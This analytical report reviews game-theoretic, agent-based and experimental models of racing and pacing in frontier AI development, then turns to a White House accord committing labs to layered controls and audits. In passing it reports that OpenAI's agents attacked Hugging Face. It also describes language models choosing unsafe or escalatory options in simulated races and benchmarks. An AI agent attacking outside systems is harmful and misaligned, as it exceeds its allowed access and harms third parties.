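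The chance of detection depends on whether the regulator chooses to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator 2 and catching a racing lab is worth 10 to it. It will inspect only if it thinks the lab races more than one time in five. If the lab always paces, the regulator stops inspecting, and the lab then has a reason to race. The only equilibrium is mixed, with the lab racing one time in five and the regulator inspecting just often enough to make the expected fine 30. Raising the fine from 100 to 300 cuts the inspection rate from 30 to 10 per cent but does not change the racing rate. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the racing rate. A legal duty to inspect avoids the problem, as do evaluators who already work inside the lab.

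### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

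If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs a small cut in safety as follows. The cut raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while five teams produce an 80 per cent chance. Halving the enmity, *e*, removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

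More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, there is no risk of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own. The risk rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if both teams know both. A team that learns its rival is close has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

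The result depends on the teams choosing only once. Because they can't respond when a rival speeds up, knowledge about rivals helps them compete but can't help them keep an agreement.

### When two firms pace without a government

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe speed without government involvement. It appeared on 24 September, shortly after Amodei's essay on pacing.

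Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which stands for alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate that never falls as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

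The outcome depends on the effective disaster rate, which is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. The right-hand column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples.

| Effective disaster rate | What the firms can settle into | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no lasting joint pacing | Below 0.5 |
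| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing is no longer an equilibrium | Above 1 |

Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the risk, so neither would want an agreement to pace. The model counts only the firms' own losses and leaves out the public's, which could be far larger. The case for outside rules is strongest in this range.

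Between the cutoffs, each firm would prefer that both pace, but cannot bring this about by slowing down alone. In the example, the effective rate is 0.9. If the firms start level at the threshold, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing together is worth 0.345. A firm slightly ahead gets 0.3396 if it paces until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Pacing first therefore leaves it 1.5 per cent worse off, which is enough to rule out slowing down alone.

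In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader slows down and waits. Then both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader has to give up its lead, which may be hard for a lab whose influence rests on having one of the best models. The leader will not wait if safety has fallen too far behind, because waiting would then sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster for too long. In the simplest version of the model, where the disaster rate is constant above the threshold, faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. It can make pacing possible where it was impossible, but does not necessarily eliminate racing.

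The threat of a race can also hold an agreement together. If the disaster rate never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible exactly when each firm always does at least as well by pacing forever as by racing forever. Both firms pace, and if either departs from the agreement, both race from then on. But cooperation between firms is not always safe. Fudenberg and Koh find that under some conditions there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both do better than they would by pacing.

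Hidden capabilities weaken the threat. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag, a rival that races secretly builds a lead before the firm can react and keeps it afterwards. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

Under their formula, if the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant 0.9, the longest tolerable lag is 0.61 units of time. Racing for that long would multiply a firm's profit by 3.4 if its rival stood still. If the rate is 0.6, the longest lag is only 0.09 units, enough to multiply its profit by 1.2. A lower disaster rate therefore requires much quicker disclosure, because the firms have less to lose from a race. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag.

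The paper suggests embedding evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, to shorten the lag. This was also the first step in Amodei's plan. In the model, evaluators would help even without the power to stop anything, as long as rivals learned what they found.

### Racing at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), first circulated in December 2025, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do all human intellectual work. The system is worth *V*, costs *I* to build and is safe with probability π. Each player loses *D* in a catastrophe, and the player who comes second gets a share *S* of the prize.

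Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it does not affect a player's choice between leading and following. Leading is better when *V* exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π).

In a winner-takes-all contest with a cost of 10, a 0.8 probability of safety and a catastrophic loss of 100, leading beats following once the value of winning, *V*, exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". At a value of 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each player tries to lead. Raising the catastrophic loss to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 12.5 but raises the upper one to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players race at a loss.

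A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has more reason to hurry. If it puts its own probability of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, its threshold in the example falls from 12.5 to zero. The incentive is strongest for players that most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rivals.

These results depend on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the rival deploys anyway, so the cautious player still faces the catastrophe. If the rival held back too, each would get 0 instead of an expected loss of 6, and the size of the catastrophe would matter a great deal. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a misaligned system exceeds the gain from being first. Their game describes the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's players already expect each other to accelerate.

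Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow the race unless it leads to new penalties or a shared prize. Some evidence against this came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused parts of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, although no new penalty forced it to.

#### Deposits, shared prizes and a broker

To close the range, Tan suggests requiring the leader to post a deposit before deployment, which it would forfeit if it released a system without independent safety certification. A deposit of 2D, or 200 in the example, would raise the threshold for leading to 62.5, the point at which the two players' combined expected payoff becomes positive. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin and recommends making the deposit as large as feasible.

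The required deposit may be smaller than Tan's formula suggests. In the formula, the leader loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe, which happens one time in five here, but according to the accompanying text, the leader forfeits it for any uncertified release. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 40 has the same effect as one of 200 under the formula. As with the enforcement threshold, the effect depends on the chance of losing the money multiplied by the amount.

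Sharing the prize also works. The second player would need a share of (1 − π)D ÷ (I + 2(1 − π)D), which is 40 per cent in the example. Companies or countries would have to agree to the split before they knew who would win.

Both remedies need an authority that can impose them on every player. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) proposes a voluntary alternative in which a broker arranges deals between labs to share computing power, data or research findings. The broker charges a fee on each deal and spends the money on alignment research. As that research raises the probability of safety, the range in which players race at a loss shrinks and eventually disappears.

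The deals themselves speed up the race, so the broker's fee has to equal the extra expected damage they cause, which makes it a Pigouvian charge. The fee also has to be lower than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it privately. Two labs that have met through the broker could leave it out next time and each save half a fee. To prevent this, Kapelko relies on excluding cheats from all future deals through the broker. The threat should deter cheating among a few labs that expect to deal often, and diamond traders have long kept one another honest in a similar way.

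The range closes when:

(1 − π)D ≤ I × S ÷ (1 − 2S)

With the numbers above, the probability of safety would have to rise from 0.8 to 0.9875 if the second-place share is 10 per cent, and to 0.999 if it is 1 per cent. If the winner takes everything, the probability would have to be 1. The proposal is therefore weakest in a winner-takes-all contest, which is also where Tan's result is most alarming.

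The broker's funding can also backfire, because some alignment research makes models more capable as well as safer. Kapelko derives a critical level for this overlap, above which the funded research speeds up the race too much for safety to win, however many deals the broker makes. The broker would therefore have to measure the overlap in every project it funds. National programmes could ignore the broker, and there is no accepted way to estimate the damage on which the fee depends. Competition law might be another obstacle, since the broker would be arranging cooperation among an industry's largest rivals.

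### Ranking outcomes instead of pricing them

All these models need payoffs, but the graph model for conflict resolution needs only rankings of the possible outcomes. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada began developing it in the 1980s, and *The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Hipel, Fang and Kilgour, 2020) reviews its first three decades. The model grew out of conflict analysis, one of the methods that van der Lei applied to Dutch policy disputes.

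The analyst lists each party's options as yes-or-no choices and treats every combination of choices as a state. The analyst then ranks the states from best to worst for each party, allowing ties, and records which states a party can reach by changing only its own choices. A state is stable for a party that has no good reason to leave it, and a state that is stable for everyone is a possible resolution. The method allows any number of parties, though the list of states grows quickly. An early study of a water dispute between Canada and the United States, using a forerunner of the method, had four parties and nine options, which gives 512 combinations before the analyst removes the impossible ones.

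Definitions of stability differ in what they count as a good reason to leave an outcome. Hipel and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China decide whether to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Under the ordinary definition, which considers only a party's own next move, mutual refusal is the only equilibrium. Definitions that Nigel Howard introduced in 1971 also consider the other party's reply. The United States would gain by abandoning joint cuts, but China could then abandon them too, leaving the United States worse off than before. Joint cuts are therefore also stable under Howard's definitions.

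#### From scores to rankings

An analyst can reconstruct the parties' rankings of outcomes without asking them. *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) does this for a dispute between two camps. It groups the outcomes by what each camp has done and what a third party has said, then ranks them using a few principles that apply equally to both camps.

Scored positions could serve the same purpose. For example, the position matrix leaves open whether Anthropic would accept one US law in place of state laws. Suppose the White House decides whether to include compulsory testing in the bill, and the bill fails unless Anthropic, which here represents everyone who wants testing, backs it. Each party's total for an outcome is the sum of its scores for the objectives that the outcome achieves. The two Anthropic columns below use +1 and −1 as its score on a single law.

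| Outcome | Anthropic (+1) | Anthropic (−1) | White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| No national law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law without testing | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| Law with testing | +4 | +2 | +2 |

If Anthropic's score is +1, it would back the law even without testing, so the White House has no reason to add testing, and the result is a law without it. If the score is −1, dropping testing would make Anthropic withdraw its support, and the bill would fail, which is the White House's worst outcome. A law with testing is then stable, provided the White House thinks one move ahead. Having no law is also stable if neither side expects the other to move.

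In this example, Anthropic does better if it dislikes a law without testing enough to refuse it. In MACTOR, the same change of score would count as a loss of common ground with the White House.

The rankings also need weaker assumptions than MACTOR's arithmetic does. They depend only on the White House caring more about a single law than about avoiding tests, and on Anthropic caring more about testing than about the state laws. Changing the White House's +3 to +2 or +4 would not affect them. With four or five objectives, however, the order would often depend on sums of scores, which would require MACTOR's stronger assumptions again.

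Scores cannot rank the outcomes of the race. Two labs that both score +3 on slowdown tools presumably prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. But the scores don't show whether either lab would prefer racing alone to mutual pacing, the preference that makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by lab employees, says that no company could easily slow down alone, which gives one part of the ranking, but the rest is a guess.

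If labs look ahead to each other's replies, mutual pacing is stable under either ranking, so guessing the right ranking matters less than it would in an ordinary game. But each lab must be able to see its rival speed up in time to respond. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) addresses a related difficulty. In its example, two nations choose whether to escalate, and the evidence about whether one of them can escalate is contradictory.

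### What the race models explain and what they omit

The race models explain how two labs can sincerely want a slowdown while neither begins one alone, which scoring their positions cannot do. But an analyst who sees labs racing can always choose payoffs that make racing the equilibrium. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does this openly, setting the strength of competition so that the model's labs race at an assumed speed. Such a model can estimate what a rule would change, but the racing is built in, so it is not evidence for the model.

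Modellers can reasonably answer the complaint that nobody has measured the payoffs. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates, and varies them to see which conclusions survive. Tan argues that the catastrophic loss cancels out whatever its size, and Fudenberg and Koh prove results for ranges of values. These approaches are better than relying on a single invented table of payoffs. But some conclusions change with the structure of the model, and varying the numbers within one model will not reveal that.

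| | A worse or likelier catastrophe | Better information about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safer choices, if it makes a rival's victory seem less bad by comparison | Usually more dangerous |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A higher disaster rate favours pacing | Helps firms keep pacing |
| Tan | A larger loss does not delay deployment | Calms the race early, but may cause a final sprint |

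The disagreement over catastrophe comes from different assumptions about how a rival would respond. Greater danger gives a lab more reason to hold back if its restraint leads others to do the same, but not if the rival will deploy regardless, because the danger is then the same whatever the lab does. Evidence on how labs react when a competitor slows down would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of how harmful a catastrophe would be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a first hint, since players in this laboratory experiment chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

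The number of players is a harder problem. Tan replies that the catastrophic loss appears in every player's payoff, so it would still cancel out with more than two players. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams, and Gan models three labs, but most of the players in these models are alike. A threat to resume racing does little to restrain a lab that never agreed to stop, such as Meta or Moonshot.

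In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a dynamic game among jurisdictions in which governments, technology companies and other parties act strategically. They predict fragmented rules with occasional bursts of cooperation, rather than full harmony or a single set of rules imposed by the United States or the EU.

None of the race models includes standards bodies or campaigners as players. Modellers could represent their effects as changes in the models' parameters. Fudenberg and Koh count institutional readiness as part of the safety threshold, so late standards would lower *g* and make pacing harder to sustain. This approach may work for CEN and CENELEC, but it works less well for campaigners. A group like Encode could raise the fine or the chance of detection by helping to pass a law, but the models treat both as given, so they cannot show when such a group would succeed.

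## Agent-based simulations and experiments with players

Agent-based models, like the small one in which two companies copied each other's testing decisions, simulate the parties' behavior step by step to find where they end up, rather than solving for equilibria.

In a larger simulation, each agent has properties as well as a decision rule. A lab agent might have cash, an AI model of a certain capability and a view of what its rivals are doing. The environment includes whatever no agent controls, such as the risk of an incident, and changes after every round of decisions. Because chance affects the results, the analyst repeats the simulation with different random numbers. To test a policy, the analyst runs the simulation with and without it on each set of random numbers, so that chance affects both equally.

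Agent-based simulations can represent things that a two-by-two payoff table leaves out. A chip supplier, a small lab and a ministry can all follow different rules, an early accident can change every later decision, and the agents can jointly produce a result that none of them wanted. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that such results are normal in AI regulation. Companies redesign products to fit the legal categories or move risky work to places with weaker monitoring, so compliance rises while the harm reappears elsewhere. Paz recommends simulating rules before adopting them, to expose side effects rather than predict outcomes.

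Every rule in an agent-based simulation is an assumption, and a model with enough rules can produce almost any history. A simulation is therefore only as good as the evidence for its rules, or the match between its output and what real people and organisations do.

### Developers that copy what pays

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built the model that much of the later work builds on. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players compare their earnings with those of others and tend to copy whatever earns more, with occasional mistakes and experiments, rather than calculating a best reply.

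The population has 100 developers, who race in pairs. A safe developer needs 100 rounds to win a prize of 10,000, while an unsafe one moves 1.5 times as fast but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. Each developer is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, starting safe and then copying its opponent's last move. In a simple form of regulation, an unsafe developer may be caught in any round and lose that round's payoff.

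The results follow from the prize's value per round of work. The table leaves out the small payments developers receive along the way.

| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At 60 per cent the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 per cent it has two equilibria, because a developer does best by matching its rival. Copying determines which equilibrium the population reaches. If half the developers are safe at 70 per cent, a safe developer earns 25 on average and an unsafe one earns 33.75, so unsafe behaviour spreads. At 90 per cent they earn 25 and 11.25, so safe behaviour spreads.

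With *s* as the speed of unsafe development, the general boundaries are:

- safety is better for the developers as a group if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent here;
- copying leads to safety only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent here.

Han and colleagues call the range between these boundaries the dilemma zone and argue that regulation helps only there. At risks below 33 per cent, they say, it would hold back beneficial innovation. That advice depends on the model measuring social welfare as the developers' average payoff. The boundaries do not change if the racers share the damage from a setback, but the model includes no harm to anyone outside the race. If an AI disaster would harm the public, a 30 per cent risk would hardly be a reason to leave developers unregulated.

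The finding about timing is more useful for frontier AI. When the prize is close, unsafe developers dominate at a 60 per cent risk even if the regulator catches them in half of all rounds, because a round's income is small compared with the prize. When the prize is very distant, income from each round matters more, and unsafe behaviour becomes rare if either detection or setbacks are likely enough. A penalty that deters a lab expecting decades of steady competition may therefore not deter one that expects to win within two years.

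Later work by the same group compared kinds of penalty. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing all unsafe behaviour reduces it in the dilemma zone but also suppresses useful risk-taking where the danger is low. Punishing only developers that have broken a voluntary commitment avoids most of this problem. The European code of practice has a similar logic, but it does not bind companies that refuse to sign it, as Meta did.

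Newer models add more parties. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), regulators, AI companies and users all change strategy over time, and some regulators choose not to regulate. The model's regulators copy one another, which fits the European Commission poorly because it has no close equivalents to copy. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal repeatedly with an AI company, and explores how competitive incentives can let companies shift growing risks onto them. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future research.

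Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the AI race were hard to get. The thresholds they found follow from their model's assumptions. The weakest assumption is probably that labs copy one another, because only a handful of labs train frontier models, and those labs differ greatly and can plan ahead.

### Firms that decide with a language model

Some modellers now describe each situation to a language model and use its answer as the agent's decision, instead of writing rules in advance. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, used this method to study whether insurance against AI failures would lead more companies to use AI.

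The simulated market has 300 firms in 11 industries, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop insurer. It runs for 300 simulated days in 100 rounds. In each round a firm sees at most three vendors, along with signals about its neighbours' choices, recent accidents and claims. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, then decides whether the firm should buy AI services or insurance, and bargains over the price. The accidents come from a separate test in which an AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as updating records and cleaning up files. A program checked the work and assigned each mistake a base loss, from 300 for an incomplete task to 12,000 for destroying files, which was then adjusted for the firm and task.

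Yuan and colleagues ran the market three times with insurance and three times without, keeping the firms and the underlying accidents the same in each pair. They also replaced the language model with fixed rules in the insured market.

| Average of three runs | Language model, no insurance | Language model, insurance | Fixed rules, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 75.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% |
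| Firms with insurance | – | 82.1% | 41.4% |
| Bankruptcies | 4.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |

Insurance seems to help a great deal in the first two columns, although the averages amount to only 13 bankruptcies in total without insurance and four with it. Panic after accidents also spread less between industries, a pattern that no firm chose. In the third column, where firms followed fixed rules, they bought half as much insurance, and the insured market looked much like the uninsured one. There was no uninsured run with fixed rules, so the comparison does not show how much insurance helps such firms. But changing how the agents decide mattered about as much as introducing insurance.

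Part of the gain in AI use also comes from the simulation's own rules. A firm adopts AI only if the language model's score clears a threshold that the simulator calculates. The formula lowers that threshold slightly when insurance is available and gives neighbours' adoption more weight. The simulation also pays valid claims before it checks whether a firm is bankrupt, so an insured firm never fails while waiting for a payout.

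Yuan and colleagues varied seven groups of assumptions one at a time, and insurance increased AI use in all fourteen tests, by between 4 and 13 percentage points. They also checked the simulated market against real ones. Adoption followed the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, and larger firms and digital industries tended to lead, as in European statistics. These are reasonable checks on adoption, but many quite different models would pass them, and they do not test the effect of insurance. The closest outside evidence for that effect is a field experiment in Ghana, where rainfall insurance led farmers to invest more.

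### Institutions that learn: Brazil's Equatorial Margin

*Margin Play* (Leitão Filho, Lima and colleagues, 2026) is the work most similar to an actor matrix. It simulates offshore oil drilling along Brazil's northern coast to examine whether the oil would benefit Maranhão, the state with the country's lowest human development index. The simulation models six institutions, each with its own powers and its own formula for measuring success.

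| Institution | What it controls | What counts most in its formula |
|---|---|---|
| Maranhão state government | Split of the budget among six uses | Infrastructure and results visible to voters (0.20 each) |
| Petrobras, the oil company | Investment and safety effort | Profit |
| ANP, the oil regulator | Speed of approvals, strictness of safety audits | Operational safety (0.45) |
| IBAMA, the environmental agency | Inspections and compensation demands | Avoiding new environmental damage (0.55) |
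| Local communities | Level of protest, stated environmental preference | A clean environment (0.25) |
| Federal government | Pace of licensing, fuel levy, inspection budget | Oil revenue (0.35) |

The weights work much like the strengths in a MACTOR position matrix. But in *Margin Play*, one institution affects another through equations for oil production, pollution, public investment and state income, not through an influence matrix. For example, the oil regulator's approvals can multiply maximum production by 0.8 to 1.2. An institution's influence can therefore differ by issue, which isn't possible in MACTOR.

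The institutions use reinforcement learning. Each tries different actions, receives a reward from its formula and shifts towards the actions that earned more, while the other five do the same. Each episode covers 30 years in 15 steps. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each of six scenarios, and the institutions' behaviour settled after 2,000 to 4,000 episodes.

Oil prices and production hardly affected the state's welfare index, which was 1.681 in the pessimistic scenario, 1.676 in the central one and 1.687 in the optimistic one. Environmental damage doubled between the central and optimistic scenarios. Removing the law that reserves oil royalties for education and health raised welfare by 6.6 per cent, because the state government could spend the money more freely. Leitão Filho and colleagues warn against treating this gain as a case for repeal, since the index leaves out fairness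 between generations.

Their main result is a sixth scenario, in which welfare rises by 17.5 per cent and environmental damage falls by more than a third. It combines six changes, including higher royalties, stronger institutions, fewer accidents and secure land rights. It also assumes steadier and rising oil prices, which no Brazilian government controls. The researchers plan to test the changes separately, but until they do, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from policy. The paper also gives two different figures for oil-price volatility in the central scenario, 0.10 and 0.20. Petrobras makes a small loss in the sixth scenario, and the simulation doesn't let it invest elsewhere, as a real company might.

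The check against real behaviour is partly circular. The researchers cite IBAMA's refusal to give Petrobras a drilling licence to justify making the simulated agency weigh environmental damage heavily. They then list that agency's steady resistance, which is consistent with the same refusal, among seven signs that the model is valid. The simulated agency can only inspect more or demand more compensation, so the model cannot reproduce either the refusal or the licence Petrobras eventually got in October 2025.

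An AI version would need such a veto because the parties disagree about that power. The position matrix for the six frontier AI actors could supply rough weights, but the equations would be much harder to write. Brazil has decades of data on oil output, royalties and public spending, whereas nobody has comparable data on how much a compulsory test delays a model or reduces the chance of an accident.

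### People in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* replaces the assumed decision rules with real choices. Domingos and Han turned the evolutionary race into an online game and analysed the choices of 338 people recruited through the platform Prolific.

Two players each run a company and choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moves a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. An unsafe choice also earns more points immediately, with 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe choice. The game has a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two share them if they are level.

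Only players who win or tie can lose everything. The chance of that is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that cautious people would play more safely than others. Neither prediction held. The first probably failed because a little unsafe play carries little risk even in the most dangerous group. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize but has a 10 per cent chance of losing it. That choice is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 each if both stay safe.

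The rival's previous move was the best predictor of unsafe choices. For a player who was level and had just played safe, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 per cent. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant and lost significance when the analysis excluded first-round choices. When the player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect of being ahead reversed. These findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

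The experiment is also the most direct test of the evolutionary models, which predicted its results poorly. At its standard setting, an evolutionary model of this game predicts that players will choose unsafe development 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. People behaved much the same in both groups. To fit the data, Domingos and Han had to make copying so weak that a strategy earning 50 points more would attract an imitator only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

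The participants played for small sums, had no staff, investors or regulators to answer to, and could harm only themselves by taking risks. The result most likely to carry over to labs is that people respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own. If labs do the same, information about a rival's safety work matters a great deal, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Language models in the same race

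In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models. Each model played against itself, producing 60 records of play, which the researchers compared with 340 from the human experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
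| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. The researchers grouped the records by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven. Every Claude Opus 5 record fell into two of them, 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three, and more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none. Opus 5 also responded strongly to risk, playing unsafe almost every time at the lowest level and almost never at the highest, while people responded mainly to their opponents.

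In this sense, the models were more extreme than people. The comparison is a little unfair, since 60 copies of one model are more like one person playing 60 times than 60 different people. But it matters for simulations that use a single model for every agent. The 300 firms in the insurance study all relied on Qwen3-8B, so although their finances and attitudes differed, their reactions probably varied less than those of 300 real managers.

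Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues varied the prompt's description of the company's executive across six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way. Human players' measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. If an analyst tells a model that it is playing a "hawkish" government, its aggressive play mostly reflects the analyst's choice of word.

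A model may also play a game without understanding it. When the researchers tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices could also change when letters replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe". These results show why a simulation should test comprehension, though they do not show that the larger models misunderstood the race.

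### Stand-ins for governments and labs

The choice of model matters at least as much when the stakes in the scenario are higher. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 scenarios they had written about dangers from AI, each structured as a simple game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

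Across the 490 scenarios built as prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the option that was best for both sides 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 per cent of the time. Two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, did so 44 and 59 per cent of the time. An analyst who used one of these models to play a government could therefore get an arms race or a treaty depending on which company's model they chose, and neither result would be evidence about the government.

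The study tests how AI systems behave and is not meant to predict what ministers do. It covers only symmetric games, in which both sides have the same options and payoffs. Cobben and colleagues argue that a regulator and a company face the same underlying dilemma as two equals. That seems doubtful in the AI dispute, where one side may be able to take the other's product off the market.

Language models can still help an analyst look for gaps in a draft rule or try out a game before inviting people to play it. For anything more, the analyst should run several models, reword the prompts, check that each model can keep track of what is happening in the game, and compare the results with a version that uses fixed rules. A conclusion that holds up would still need testing against decisions by real organisations. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, the White House's request to OpenAI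 and the two companies' replies would make a small test set, provided the models' training data did not cover them.

### Role-play with human experts

Role-play exercises also use human players but have few fixed rules. Teams act as governments or companies, invent their own moves, and negotiate while facilitators decide what happens next. Players can therefore find options that a modeller did not include, such as a leak to the press or a secret side deal.

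Intelligence Rising is the best-known exercise on AI races. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions held over four years, based on the facilitators' experience. Races between teams tended to be destabilising. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

The summer of 2026 loosely fits that account, since labs' employees published *Pacing the Frontier* a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But patterns this broad would fit many possible courses of events. The facilitators also decide how dangerous the simulated AI becomes and when a crisis strikes, so they partly create the patterns they later report. In a stricter test, teams would play out a real dispute before its outcome was known and record the moves they expected. Other groups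 would forecast the same events without playing, to show whether acting out the conflict improves predictions.

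## The White House Accord as a test of the three approaches

On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted a lunch at the White House for the heads of several American technology companies. Later that day the White House published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint commitment that he and six AI and chip companies had signed. The accord is a fair test case for the three approaches because most of the parties had already published their positions, and the next two months brought some evidence of how much the commitment meant in practice.

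### What the companies signed

The Accord has one page of text and one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI while Altman spoke at its developer conference. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

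Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit themselves to four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
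3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

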